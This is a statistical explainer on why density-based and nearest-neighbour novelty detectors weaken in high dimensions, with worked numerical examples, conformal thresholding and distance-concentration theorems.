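# The curse of dimensionality in density-based and nearest-neighbour novelty detection

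## Novelty detection by estimated density and by distance to known examples

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new observation resembles a collection of examples known to be normal. Engineers use it to detect faults in gearboxes and power stations, banks use it to detect fraudulent payments, and hospitals use it to support diagnosis. Normal records are plentiful in these fields, but records of the events to be detected are scarce or do not exist. For example, nobody has a representative sample of the ways a nuclear plant can fail. A novelty detector is therefore a rule, learned only from normal examples, that accepts or flags each new point. Machine-learning papers also use the terms one-class classification, anomaly detection and outlier detection, though these differ slightly in meaning.

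Each of the n examples is a list of d numbers, its coordinates. A machine with one temperature sensor and one vibration sensor gives d = 2, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels gives d = 784. Two classical families of detector work directly on these coordinates, and both become less effective as d grows. Density-based detectors estimate how densely the examples are packed around the new point, and nearest-neighbour detectors measure its distance to the closest examples.

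This weakening is usually called the curse of dimensionality, a term that comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020) traces it to the preface of one of his books, where it referred to the computational difficulty of optimizing over many variables. A grid with ten values on each axis has $10^{10}$ points in ten dimensions and $10^{20}$ in twenty, so searching all of them soon becomes infeasible. In statistics, the phrase now covers several effects with separate causes, and a detector can be affected by one but not another.

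### Density and the kernel estimate

The density at a point is the probability that a new normal example lands in a small region around it, divided by the volume of that region. Density can therefore exceed one, and its raw value means little on its own. Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026), in *When lookout sees crackle*, therefore compare densities with one another. They count a point as anomalous if a random draw from the distribution has less than a chosen probability α of landing where the density is as low or lower. Their detector, lookout, estimates the density with kernels.

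A kernel density estimate places a small smooth bump on every example and averages the bumps. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, writes it as

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_i}{h}\right)$$

where $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the examples, K is the shape of the bump and h, the bandwidth, is its width. The factor $h^d$ keeps the total probability at one, since widening a bump by a factor h in each of d directions multiplies its volume by $h^d$. A common choice for K is the Gaussian bell curve. The shape matters little, according to Chen, and the bandwidth matters a great deal; how to choose it is a subject of its own.

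Suppose four normal examples lie on a line at 1, 2, 3 and 6, each with a Gaussian bump with h = 1. The height of a bump is 0.399 at its centre, 0.242 one unit away, 0.0044 three units away and 0.0001 four units away. At the new point x = 2, the four contributions are 0.242, 0.399, 0.242 and 0.0001. They add up to 0.883, and dividing by n = 4 gives an estimated density of 0.221. At x = 9, only the example at 6, three units away, contributes appreciably, and the estimate is 0.0044 / 4 = 0.0011, about 200 times lower. A detector with a threshold between these two estimates accepts 2 and flags 9.

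The estimated density at 6 is 0.101, which seems reasonably high, but nearly all of it comes from the bump centred on the example there. The density drops to 0.0015 when it is estimated from the other three examples. An example that helped build the estimate always looks more normal than it should, so lookout leaves each point out before scoring it. For the same reason, setting a threshold requires examples that were not used to fit the estimate.

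### The distance to the k-th neighbour

The k-nearest-neighbour score, which uses no bumps, is the distance r from the new point to its k-th nearest example. A large value suggests novelty. With k = 2 and the same four examples, the score is 1 at x = 2 and 6 at x = 9.

This distance is also an estimate of density in disguise. The ball of radius r around the new point holds k of the n examples, so its probability is roughly k/n. Its volume is $V r^d$, where V is the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions, $\pi^{d/2} / \Gamma(d/2 + 1)$. (The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions.) Probability divided by volume gives

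$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{k}{n V r^d}$$

On a line, the ball of radius one is the interval from −1 to 1, so V = 2. At x = 2 the estimate is 2 / (4 × 2 × 1) = 0.25, close to the kernel estimate of 0.221. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) explains that a kernel estimate with a flat bump fixes a volume and counts the examples inside it, while the nearest-neighbour estimate fixes the count and expands the volume until it holds that many examples.

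| New point | Kernel estimate (h = 1) | Distance to 2nd nearest example | Nearest-neighbour estimate (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.221 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 4.5 | 0.069 | 1.5 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 0.101 | 3 | 0.083 |
| 9 | 0.0011 | 6 | 0.042 |

The methods disagree about the middle rows. The kernel estimate gives a higher density at 6, where there is a single isolated example, than in the gap at 4.5. The nearest-neighbour method with k = 2 reverses the order, because one nearby example is not enough to lower the novelty score. Away from the data, a Gaussian kernel's density falls quickly, whereas the nearest-neighbour estimate on a line only halves when the distance doubles. The total area under the nearest-neighbour estimate is infinite, so it is not a proper density, but this does not harm a detector because it uses only the order of the scores.

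Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry proposed the estimate in 1965 and, according to *Model selection of stochastic simulation algorithm based on generalized divergence measures* (2014), suggested a k of about √n, or 100 neighbours for 10,000 examples. For the estimate to converge on the true density, k has to grow with n, but more slowly than n. If k stays fixed, the estimate remains noisy however large n becomes. *Nearest neighbor density functional estimation from inverse Laplace transform* (2018) states the known result that n times the volume of the ball then tends to a gamma distribution with shape k. The standard deviation of that distribution is $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its mean, so the measured volume typically varies by about 100% of its mean for k = 1, 32% for k = 10 and 10% for k = 100.

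For fixed k, n and d, the density estimate falls as the distance r to the k-th neighbour rises, so a threshold on r flags the same points as the corresponding threshold on the estimate. Because the estimate depends on r raised to the power d, the same difference in density produces a smaller relative difference in distance as d grows. If the density falls to a tenth, the k-th neighbour is about ten times as far away in one dimension, but only about 26% farther in 10 dimensions and 2.3% farther in 100.

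Both methods also depend on the units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes that coordinate count a thousand times as much in every distance. The usual remedy is to rescale the data by an estimate of its covariance, and the revised version of lookout uses an estimate that a few outliers cannot distort.

### Setting the threshold

A novelty detector flags a point when its score exceeds a threshold, which can be set using held-out normal examples. The normal examples are split into two parts. The score is built on one part and then computed for the m examples in the other. The threshold depends on α, the acceptable rate of false alarms, which are normal points that the detector flags. When the held-out scores are sorted from low to high, the threshold is the score at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The detector flags any new point that scores above it.

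With m = 999 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th score. If the new point is normal, it comes from the same distribution as the 999 held-out examples, so (ties aside) its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the joint ranking. The detector flags it only if it takes one of the top 50, which has probability 50/1,000, or 5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives this procedure and proves that the false-alarm rate stays at or below α for any score. The proof does not depend on the number of dimensions or the quality of the density estimate.

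The guarantee has limits, though none of them depends on d. It holds on average over the random choice of held-out examples, but a user has only one such set. According to the same tutorial, a detector with 1,000 held-out examples and α = 0.1 typically accepts between 88% and 92% of normal points, so its real false alarm rate may be 8% or 12%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, note that a user with an unlucky set will keep getting too many false alarms. They construct a stricter version that holds for the user's particular set with a probability the user chooses, though it sometimes catches fewer outliers. The held-out examples must also be clean. Outliers among them usually raise the threshold, and *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that the resulting loss in detection can be substantial.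 Finally, the guarantee no longer applies if normal points start coming from a different source, for example if the threshold was set on morning photographs and the detector is then used on afternoon ones.

### Where dimension does its damage

The detector can also make the opposite error and accept a novel point, which is called missed novelty. The ranking argument does not limit how often this happens. If a score assigns every point a random number, its threshold will hold false alarms to 5% as reliably as any other score's, but the detector will miss 95% of novel points.

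Something similar can happen with a sensible score. In a standard example, the data are 10,000 independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and unit variance in each of d coordinates. The density depends only on the distance from the origin, so flagging low density means flagging points whose squared length (the sum of their squared coordinates) is large. Suppose the detector uses the exact density and a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, and it receives a novel point whose first coordinate is 4 and whose other coordinates are typical. A Gaussian coordinate is at least that far from zero about once in 16,000 draws.

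| Dimensions d | Threshold on squared length | False alarms | Missed novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 5% | 0% |
| 10 | 18.3 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 124.3 | 5% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1,074.7 | 5% | 91% |

The odd coordinate adds 16 to the squared length where a normal one adds 1 on average, an excess of 15. The squared length of normal points has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 4.5 in 10 dimensions, 14 in 100 and 45 in 1,000. The excess therefore stands out in 10 dimensions but is well within ordinary variation in 1,000, where the detector does barely better than random numbers. The false-alarm rate stays constant, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the problem. Someone who knew to check only the first coordinate would catch the point every time, so the information is still in the data, but the score dilutes it. A real detector also has to estimate the density, so it does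 even worse.

A better threshold cannot supply the missing guarantee, because novel points may come from anywhere, including places where normal points also occur. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) studies a closely related task and shows that any theory of when such learning succeeds requires assumptions about the distributions involved. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) obtains positive results by adding assumptions, such as a fixed minimum gap between novel and normal points. Whether real data have such a gap is an empirical question, and the answer differs between applications.

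### Boundaries close to the data

In many applications, a missed novelty does far more harm than a false alarm. For example, a missed crack in a helicopter's gearbox can cause a crash, while a false alarm wastes an afternoon on a needless inspection. In such cases it makes sense to draw the boundary close around the known examples and accept rejecting some normal points, particularly if nobody can list the possible novelties in advance.

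Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an essay on AI alignment, describes this aim as learning a conservative concept, a category that is simple and admits as few instances as possible beyond the known positive ones. In its example, a learner is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits these answers, but it also admits −1 and $9^{999}$, which share little with the examples except being odd. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is simple and much more conservative, with nine members. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and has seven. A list of the four known numbers would be the most conservative, but it is not simple and would reject every new instance. Unlike a novelty detector, this learner also has three negative examples. The essay proposes conservative concepts for AI systems that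 should keep to outcomes and plans like those people have already approved. The examples in that setting are states of the world, which take many more coordinates to describe than a whole number does.

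## Empty space and the location of volume in high dimensions

Both classical detectors score a new point using the examples in its neighbourhood. These scores reflect the density at the point only if the density is roughly constant across the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood must therefore be small, but it must also contain some examples. A few thousand examples are enough to meet both conditions in two or three dimensions, but no realistic number is enough in a hundred, because volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of length.

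### The width of a neighbourhood

Suppose the examples are spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube inside it with side s has volume $s^d$ and on average holds that share of the examples. To hold a share p, its side must be $p^{1/d}$. The √n rule gives 100 neighbours for 10,000 examples, so p = 0.01.

| Dimensions d | Side of a sub-cube that holds 1% | Share held by a sub-cube of side 0.5 |
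|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.00098 |
| 100 | 0.955 | $7.9 \times 10^{-31}$ |

In two dimensions, a sub-cube with 1% of the unit cube's volume covers a tenth of each axis, which is local in the ordinary sense. In ten dimensions it covers 63% of each axis, and in a hundred, 95.5%. The ten-dimensional example comes from a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification* adds that some of the nearest neighbours of the cube's centre can then be closer to the outside of the cube than to the centre, because the sub-cube extends 0.315 from the centre in each direction, leaving only 0.185 to the wall. A density estimate from such a neighbourhood averages over most of the range of every coordinate, so it hides narrow gaps in the data where a novel point might fall.

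### Volume near the surface and towards the corners

Shrinking the radius of a $d$-dimensional ball by 5% multiplies its volume by $0.95^d$, so the outer 5% of the radius holds $1 - 0.95^d$ of the volume. This is 14% in three dimensions, 40% in ten and 99.4% in a hundred. *The Curse of Dimensionality* gives the general formula $1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^d$ for a shell of thickness ε, and a value of 92.3% for a 5% shell in 50 dimensions. The argument doesn't depend on the shape being a ball, so it also holds for a cube. In a hundred dimensions, almost all points drawn uniformly from either shape lie close to its surface, and the interior is practically empty.

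In high dimensions, a ball also takes up very little of the cube around it. The largest ball that fits into a cube of side 1 has radius 0.5 and volume $V / 2^d$, where V is again the volume of a ball of radius one. It fills 79% of the square in two dimensions and 52% of the cube in three, but only 0.25% in ten dimensions and about $2 \times 10^{-70}$ of the cube in a hundred. The rest lies towards the corners. The middle of each face stays 0.5 from the centre whatever the dimension, while the corners are $\sqrt{d}/2$ away, which is 1.6 in ten dimensions and 5 in a hundred. A typical point in the cube is about $\sqrt{d/12}$ from the centre, or 2.9 in a hundred dimensions, which is far outside the ball but well short of a corner. It is therefore a little loose to say, as people sometimes do, that all the volume moves into the corners.

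Suppose a kernel density estimate uses a flat, round kernel of radius 0.5, which is as wide as the cube, and the new point is at the centre. With 10,000 examples in ten dimensions, about 25 fall within that radius. In twenty dimensions, the chance that any do is about 1 in 4,000, so the estimated density at the centre is almost always zero, although the true density is 1 throughout the cube.

The opening chapter of *Multivariate Density Estimation* (Scott, 2015) reviews this geometry because it affects methods that assume no particular formula for the density. The preface to the first edition, from 1992, describes density estimation as a powerful tool in higher dimensions, with particular emphasis on data with three and four variables, which is very few compared with image data.

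### The distance to the nearest example

The same power of d controls how close the nearest example is likely to be. Suppose n examples are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and the new point is at its centre. An example lies within distance r of the centre with probability $r^d$, so all n lie farther away with probability $(1 - r^d)^n$. Setting this to one half gives the median distance to the nearest example:

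$$r = \left(1 - 2^{-1/n}\right)^{1/d} \approx \left(\frac{\ln 2}{n}\right)^{1/d}$$

The distance is therefore proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. The table gives the median distance for 10,000 examples and the number of examples needed to reduce it to 0.1.

| Dimensions d | Median distance with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for a median of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00007 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 69 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 693 |
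| 10 | 0.38 | 6.9 billion |
| 100 | 0.91 | $6.9 \times 10^{99}$ |

In half of all samples of 10,000 examples drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, no example lies within 0.91 of the centre. The centre is the most favourable location for finding a close neighbour, since a ball of a given size around any other point may extend outside the region that contains the data.

Halving the distance to the nearest example in $d$ dimensions takes $2^d$ times as many examples. *The Surprising Shape of Normal Distributions in High Dimensions* gives the same factor for volume: a cube of width 2 is 8 times as large as a unit cube in three dimensions and 1,024 times as large in ten. A detector with 10,000 examples in ten dimensions would need about 10 million to halve that distance. In a hundred dimensions the factor is about $10^{30}$, so collecting more data can't solve the problem.

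The exponent $1/d$ does not depend on the examples being evenly spread. If the examples have density $p(x)$ around the new point, the median distance to the nearest one is roughly $(\ln 2 / (n V p(x)))^{1/d}$, provided that $n$ is large enough for the density to stay almost constant over that distance. Ten thousand examples are usually enough in two or three dimensions. In a hundred dimensions no data set is nearly large enough, so the formula shows how slowly the distance would eventually shrink as $n$ grows but does not estimate its actual value well.

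### The empty-space phenomenon

Statisticians call this sparseness the empty-space phenomenon. *The Curse of Dimensionality*, a chapter on data reduction, explains that the same number of data points are much farther apart in a higher-dimensional space. David Scott and James Thompson described the phenomenon in a 1983 paper on density estimation in higher dimensions, and Silverman's *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986) helped make it familiar. Lee and Verleysen's *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* lists it as a typical example of the curse of dimensionality.

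With 10,000 examples, even a very coarse grid is mostly empty in high dimensions. Cutting every axis of the cube in half gives $2^d$ cells. In ten dimensions there are 1,024 cells, so evenly spread examples would put about ten in each. In 14 dimensions there are more cells than examples. In 20 there are over a million cells, and at least 99% of them are empty however the examples are arranged.

A novelty detector can't tell from an empty cell alone whether normal points never occur there or the sample is just too small to include one. If normal points are spread evenly in 20 dimensions, about 99% of new ones land in a cell that contains none of the 10,000 examples. A detector that flagged every empty cell would therefore flag nearly all normal points, but one that accepted them all would accept everything. The examples alone don't determine which empty regions are safe to accept, so the detector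 must rely on an assumption about the density, such as how smoothly it varies.

### Where the mass of a Gaussian lies

Real data are rarely spread evenly through a cube. The Gaussian in the standard example has a density that peaks at the origin and falls steadily in every direction. Most of the examples lie near the peak in one or two dimensions, but not in high dimensions.

The probability of landing at about distance r from the origin is the density there multiplied by the volume of a thin shell of radius r. The density is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$ and the shell's volume to $r^{d-1}$. The lecture slides *Introduction to Machine Learning* explain that the density falls as r increases, while the volume grows. In ten dimensions, a shell at distance 3 has 19,683 times the volume of an equally thin shell at distance 1, and the density is only about 55 times lower, so the outer shell holds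 about 360 times as many points. Between distances 3 and 6, the volume grows by a factor of 512 but the density falls by a factor of about 730,000, so the shell at distance 6 holds far fewer points than the one at distance 3.

The product is largest at $r = \sqrt{d - 1}$, which is 3 in ten dimensions and 9.9 in a hundred. Distances from the origin vary little around this value. Their standard deviation is close to 0.7 in ten dimensions and hardly changes after that, while the average distance keeps growing like √d, so the shell becomes thinner relative to its radius.

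| Dimensions d | Distance from the origin, middle 95% of points | Share of points where the density is below 1% of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 2.2 | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 2.7 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.9 to 3.6 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.8 to 4.5 | 51% |
| 20 | 3.1 to 5.8 | 98% |
| 100 | 8.6 to 11.4 | almost 100% |

The last column follows from the formula for the density, which is below 1% of its peak wherever the squared distance from the origin exceeds 2 ln 100, or 9.21. In one dimension, only 0.24% of normal points have a density this low, so such a point deserves a second look. In ten dimensions, 51% do, and a rule that flags anything below 1% of the peak would raise a false alarm for each of them. Low density does not by itself mark a point as unusual, so a fixed fraction of the peak cannot serve as the threshold.

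Silverman notes that a kernel estimate with a fixed bandwidth tends to show spurious noise in the tails of a long-tailed distribution, where examples are scarce. A detector can often tolerate this noise in one dimension, because few normal points lie in the tails, but in many dimensions nearly all the normal points lie in the region of relatively low density.

The shell also causes detectors to miss some novelties. The origin, with all 100 coordinates exactly zero, has the highest density of any point, so a density-based detector rates it as the most normal point. Yet a normal point has a chance of only about $10^{-15}$ of falling within distance 5 of it. The nearest-neighbour score also misses the origin. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the example nearest to the origin is typically about 7.4 away, whereas a typical normal point is about 11 from its own nearest example, so the score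 rates the origin as more normal than a typical normal point. A detector that also flagged points unusually close to the origin would catch it, but neither classical score includes this check.

### Which facts depend on the data

The volumes of sub-cubes, shells and inscribed balls are the same whatever the data look like. Similarly, 10,000 examples can occupy at most 10,000 cells, however they are distributed. But the share of examples in a region depends on the data, so a sub-cube with 1% of the volume holds 1% of the examples only if they are evenly spread.

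Independence between coordinates matters more here than the even spread does. If the coordinates are independent, replacing each with its rank among the examples makes it nearly uniform. In ten dimensions, a box with equal sides that holds 1% of the examples must then again span about 63% of the ranks on every axis. If all the coordinates are instead copies of one measurement, a box needs to span only 1% of the ranks on each axis to hold 1% of the examples, in any number of dimensions.

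The nearest-neighbour law does not require independence, but it does require data that fill all d dimensions. Data confined to a curve or surface follow the same law, with d replaced by the lower dimension of that curve or surface.

The shell around the origin depends on the coordinates being independent, or nearly so, but they need not be Gaussian. Uniform coordinates also produce a shell, at distance $\sqrt{d/12}$ from the centre of the unit cube. Correlation can spread the distances so widely that the shell is no longer thin. In the standard example with 100 dimensions, the squared distance from the origin has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 14. If every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.5, the mean is still 100 but the standard deviation rises to 72. Such correlation is common in practice. Lee and Verleysen observe that systems built from many similar units, such as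 sensor arrays, are often partly redundant, so their measurements are not independent.

Correlation does not change the share of points at low density. Rescaling a correlated Gaussian by its covariance turns it into the standard one and multiplies every density by the same constant, so in ten dimensions 51% of points fall below 1% of the peak density for any Gaussian that fills the space. Distributions of other shapes can have a different share. In a uniformly filled cube the density is the same everywhere, so no normal point falls below 1% of the peak.

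## When all points become nearly equidistant

In the standard example with 100 dimensions, a typical new point lies about 11 from the nearest of the 10,000 examples and about 17.5 from the farthest. In one dimension, these distances are about 0.0001 and 4.8. As d grows, the distances from a point to all others become nearly equal, an effect called distance concentration. This can stop nearest-neighbour detectors from working, because they rank points by distance, but whether it does depends on how the novel points differ from the normal ones.

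### The theorem of Beyer and colleagues

In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a general condition under which distances concentrate. Take a new point and n examples drawn independently from one distribution, and let D be the distance from the new point to one of the examples. The condition concerns the relative variance of D, which is its variance divided by the square of its mean:

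$$\mathrm{RV} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\mathrm{E}(D)^2}$$

Doubling every distance leaves RV unchanged, so it measures the spread of the distances relative to their typical size. If RV tends to zero as d grows, then for every margin ε > 0

$$P\left[D_{\max} \le (1 + \varepsilon)\, D_{\min}\right] \to 1$$

where $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ are the distances to the nearest and farthest examples. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the farthest example is almost certain to be at most 1% farther away than the nearest once d is large enough. The condition may also use any fixed positive power of the distance, which helps because squared distances are easier to calculate with.

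The proof takes four steps.

1. Divide every distance by the mean distance. The scaled distances have mean 1 and variance RV, which tends to zero.
2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a given scaled distance differs from 1 by more than δ is at most RV/δ².
3. The probability that any of the n scaled distances does so is at most n × RV/δ². Since n is fixed, this also tends to zero.
4. All n scaled distances therefore almost certainly lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, so the largest divided by the smallest is at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). A small enough δ brings this as close to 1 as desired.

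Beyer and colleagues use a general limit theorem for the last two steps, but Chebyshev's inequality makes the role of n explicit. The argument uses no geometry, so it applies to any sequence of distance distributions whose relative variance goes to zero.

### When the number of points grows too

The theorem holds for any fixed n. If n grows with d, the third step can fail, because n × RV no longer has to tend to zero. But Chebyshev's inequality gives a very loose bound. In the standard example, the nearest and farthest of n examples lie only about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations from the mean distance, so the distances still concentrate as long as ln n grows more slowly than d. Preserving the contrast between near and far requires n to grow exponentially with d.

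Beyer and colleagues give an example in which the data are random corners of a d-dimensional cube. Nearest neighbours become meaningful again only when the number of points, n, comes close to the number of corners, $2^d$, which is about $10^{30}$ in 100 dimensions. More realistic increases in n help little. In the standard example with 100 dimensions, raising n from 10,000 to a million increases the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest only from 1.6 to 1.8.

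### Simulations and exceptions

Beyer and colleagues ran simulations with a million points and 1,000 query points to find the dimension at which the effect starts to matter, since a limit theorem does not give it. With uniform, independent coordinates, the ratio of farthest to nearest distance was around $10^7$ in one dimension. It had fallen by six orders of magnitude at ten dimensions, and at twenty the farthest point was only four times as far away as the nearest. They conclude that the distinction between near and far points can blur with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

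Correlation between coordinates does not necessarily prevent this. In another simulation, each coordinate was a new random number plus half the previous coordinate, so every pair was correlated, and the variance grew from one coordinate to the next. The ratio fell almost exactly as it did for independent coordinates. Correlations weaken quickly along such a chain, so coordinates far apart in it vary almost independently.

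The speed of concentration can differ greatly, however. Beyer and colleagues show that distances concentrate even when the coordinates are independent Gaussians with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, although the later coordinates hardly vary. For independent Gaussian coordinates with variances $\sigma_i^2$, the relative variance of the squared distance is

$$\frac{2 \sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}$$

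which equals 2/d if all the variances are the same. With the shrinking variances, 100 coordinates concentrate only as much as about 16 equal ones, and a million as much as about 126.

The condition fails if all coordinates are copies of one measurement, because the points then lie on a line and the problem stays one-dimensional. It also fails if the points lie on a plane. In the simulation of the plane case, the ratio with 100 coordinates stayed about as high as for one- or two-dimensional data.

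Clustered data are another exception. If the clusters are far enough apart and the new point falls inside one of them, that cluster is clearly nearer than the others. Distances to the points within the cluster may still concentrate, so the useful result is the whole cluster rather than its nearest member. A novelty detector, however, also has to handle points that need not belong to any cluster. Beyer and colleagues add that for such points, the choice of nearest cluster can become as arbitrary as the choice of nearest point.

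A close match can even become easier to recognise as d grows. Suppose the new point is a copy of a stored example with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to each coordinate. In ten dimensions, the new point lies about 1.5 from the original and 1.6 from the nearest other example, so another example is often nearer than the original. In 100 dimensions, these distances are about 5 and 12, so the original is clearly the nearest.

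Beyer and colleagues also examined about 13,500 images, each described by a 256-value colour histogram that they had reduced to 64 dimensions. For 15% of the images, at least half of the others lay within three times the distance to the nearest one. They took this as a warning that contrast was much lower than intuition from two or three dimensions suggests. Contrast was still far higher than independent coordinates would give. In a dataset with the same number of points and 64 independent Gaussian coordinates, half the data would lie within about 1.4 times the nearest distance for a typical point. The images therefore had much more structure than a model with independent coordinates assumes, even after the reduction.

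### The converse and shared factors

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for concentration. In 2009, Durrant and Kabán published a converse in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*: if the relative variance does not tend to zero, the ratio of farthest to nearest distance does not tend to one. They assume that the sample is large enough for the mean distance to lie between the smallest and largest observed distances.

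Durrant and Kabán's proof needs one more assumption. Its last step infers that the variance vanishes because the scaled distances converge in probability to 1, but this does not always follow. Suppose each distance equals √d with probability 1/d and is otherwise almost exactly 1. When d is large, any fixed number of distances will almost certainly be nearly equal. Yet the relative variance tends to 1, because the rare large distances add (√d)² × 1/d = 1 to the mean square. A fixed upper limit on the scaled distances would rule out such cases. The problem does not affect their main use of the result, which is to explain why correlated data can escape concentration.

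They consider linear latent-variable models, in which a few hidden factors influence many coordinates. With a single factor y, coordinate i is

$$x_i = a_i y + \delta_i$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of the factor's influence and $\delta_i$ is independent noise. For example, y could be the overall brightness of a photograph, which affects every pixel. As d grows, the relative variance of the squared length tends to the limit of

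$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y^2)}{\left(\mathrm{E}[y^2] + \sum_i \mathrm{E}[\delta_i^2] \big/ \sum_i a_i^2\right)^2}$$

Suppose the factor and the noise are both standard Gaussians, and $a_i$ is 1 for coordinates that the factor influences and 0 for the rest. If the factor influences every coordinate, the limit is 0.5 and distances do not concentrate. The limit falls to 0.017 if the factor influences a tenth of the coordinates, and to 0.0002 if it influences a hundredth. If the number of influenced coordinates stays fixed while pure noise coordinates accumulate, the limit is zero. Durrant and Kabán confirmed this pattern in simulations with 25,000 points.

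Durrant and Kabán found that distances need not concentrate even when there are many hidden factors. In one simulation, the number of coordinates and the number of independent factors both rose to 1,000, but the relative variance did not fall towards zero. The strengths were random positive numbers between 0 and 3, so about three quarters of the factors' combined variance lay along a single shared direction. When the strengths for different factors were orthogonal instead, adding factors made the distances concentrate.

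Durrant and Kabán then compared gene activity data with collections of text, both with thousands of coordinates. In the most concentrated gene data set, which had 9,857 measurements on each of 25 samples, at least half of the other samples lay within 1.3 times the distance to the nearest neighbour, whichever sample was the starting point. Researchers had earlier called these data "anti-learnable". The distances between texts were much more spread out, including those in a collection of 1,740 conference papers described by 13,649 words.

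They suggest that concentration helps explain why gene data are harder to classify. The comparison supports this only weakly, since the data sets also differ in noise, number of classes and sample size. A larger sample tends to contain a closer nearest neighbour, which by itself makes the distances look less concentrated.

### The standard example

In the standard example, the difference between two points is Gaussian with variance 2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance has mean 2d and standard deviation $\sqrt{8d}$. Near the mean, a small change in the squared distance changes the distance by that amount divided by $2\sqrt{2d}$. The distance is therefore about $\sqrt{2d}$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{8d} / (2\sqrt{2d}) = 1$, whatever d is. Its relative variance is about 1/(2d).

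The table gives the distances from a new point to the nearest and farthest of 10,000 examples. The new point is at distance √d from the origin, which is typical of a normal point.

| Dimensions d | Mean distance between two points | Standard deviation | Nearest example | Farthest example | Farthest / nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.0001 | 4.8 | 34,000 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
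| 100 | 14.1 | 1.00 | 10.9 | 17.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 1.00 | 41.4 | 48.0 | 1.2 |

The gap between the nearest and farthest distances is 4.8 in one dimension and about 6.6 in both 100 and 1,000 dimensions. The ratio of the two distances tends to one because both grow while the gap stays about the same. Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, proved that for a fixed number of points the expected gap stays bounded under Euclidean distance. Under Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, it grows like √d.

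### What concentration does to a novelty score

Adding the same constant to every novelty score and to the threshold changes none of a detector's decisions. In high dimensions, most of a large distance is such a constant. The mean squared distance from a point x to a random draw from the d-dimensional standard Gaussian is $\lVert x \rVert^2 + d$, where $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the squared length of x and d is the same for every point. Ranking points by this mean therefore gives the same order as ranking them by squared length, which is also the order given by the exact density.

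The squared lengths of normal points have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, or about 14 in 100 dimensions. If a novel point is a normal one with its coordinates shifted by $s_1, \dots, s_d$, the shifts add $s_1^2 + \dots + s_d^2$ to its squared length on average. Detection depends on how large this sum is relative to $\sqrt{2d}$.

When d = 100, a shift of three standard deviations in one coordinate adds 9 to the score, which is less than the standard deviation of normal scores. A shift of one standard deviation in every coordinate adds 100, about seven times that standard deviation, even though the shift in any single coordinate is unremarkable. The table shows how often a detector that uses the exact density misses each kind of novel point at a 5% false-alarm rate.

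| Dimensions d | Missed: shift of 3 in one coordinate | Missed: shift of 1 in every coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 83% |
| 10 | 51% | 46% |
| 100 | 84% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 93% | almost 0% |

The distances between normal points concentrate equally in both columns. If a novel point is shifted in only one coordinate, extra dimensions add only noise. If it is shifted in every coordinate, the signal grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, d, and the noise only in proportion to √d, so detection improves.

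In *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) make the same distinction between relevant coordinates, where an outlier differs from normal points, and irrelevant ones, where it does not. They added an outlier with the value 2 in every coordinate to 100,000 draws from a standard Gaussian. In one dimension this value is unremarkable, since about 5% of normal points are at least as far from zero. In 100 dimensions the outlier's squared distance from the origin is 400, compared with about 100 for a normal point. They conclude that concentration itself is not the main problem, and that an outlier that deviates in every coordinate stands out more as dimensions are added.

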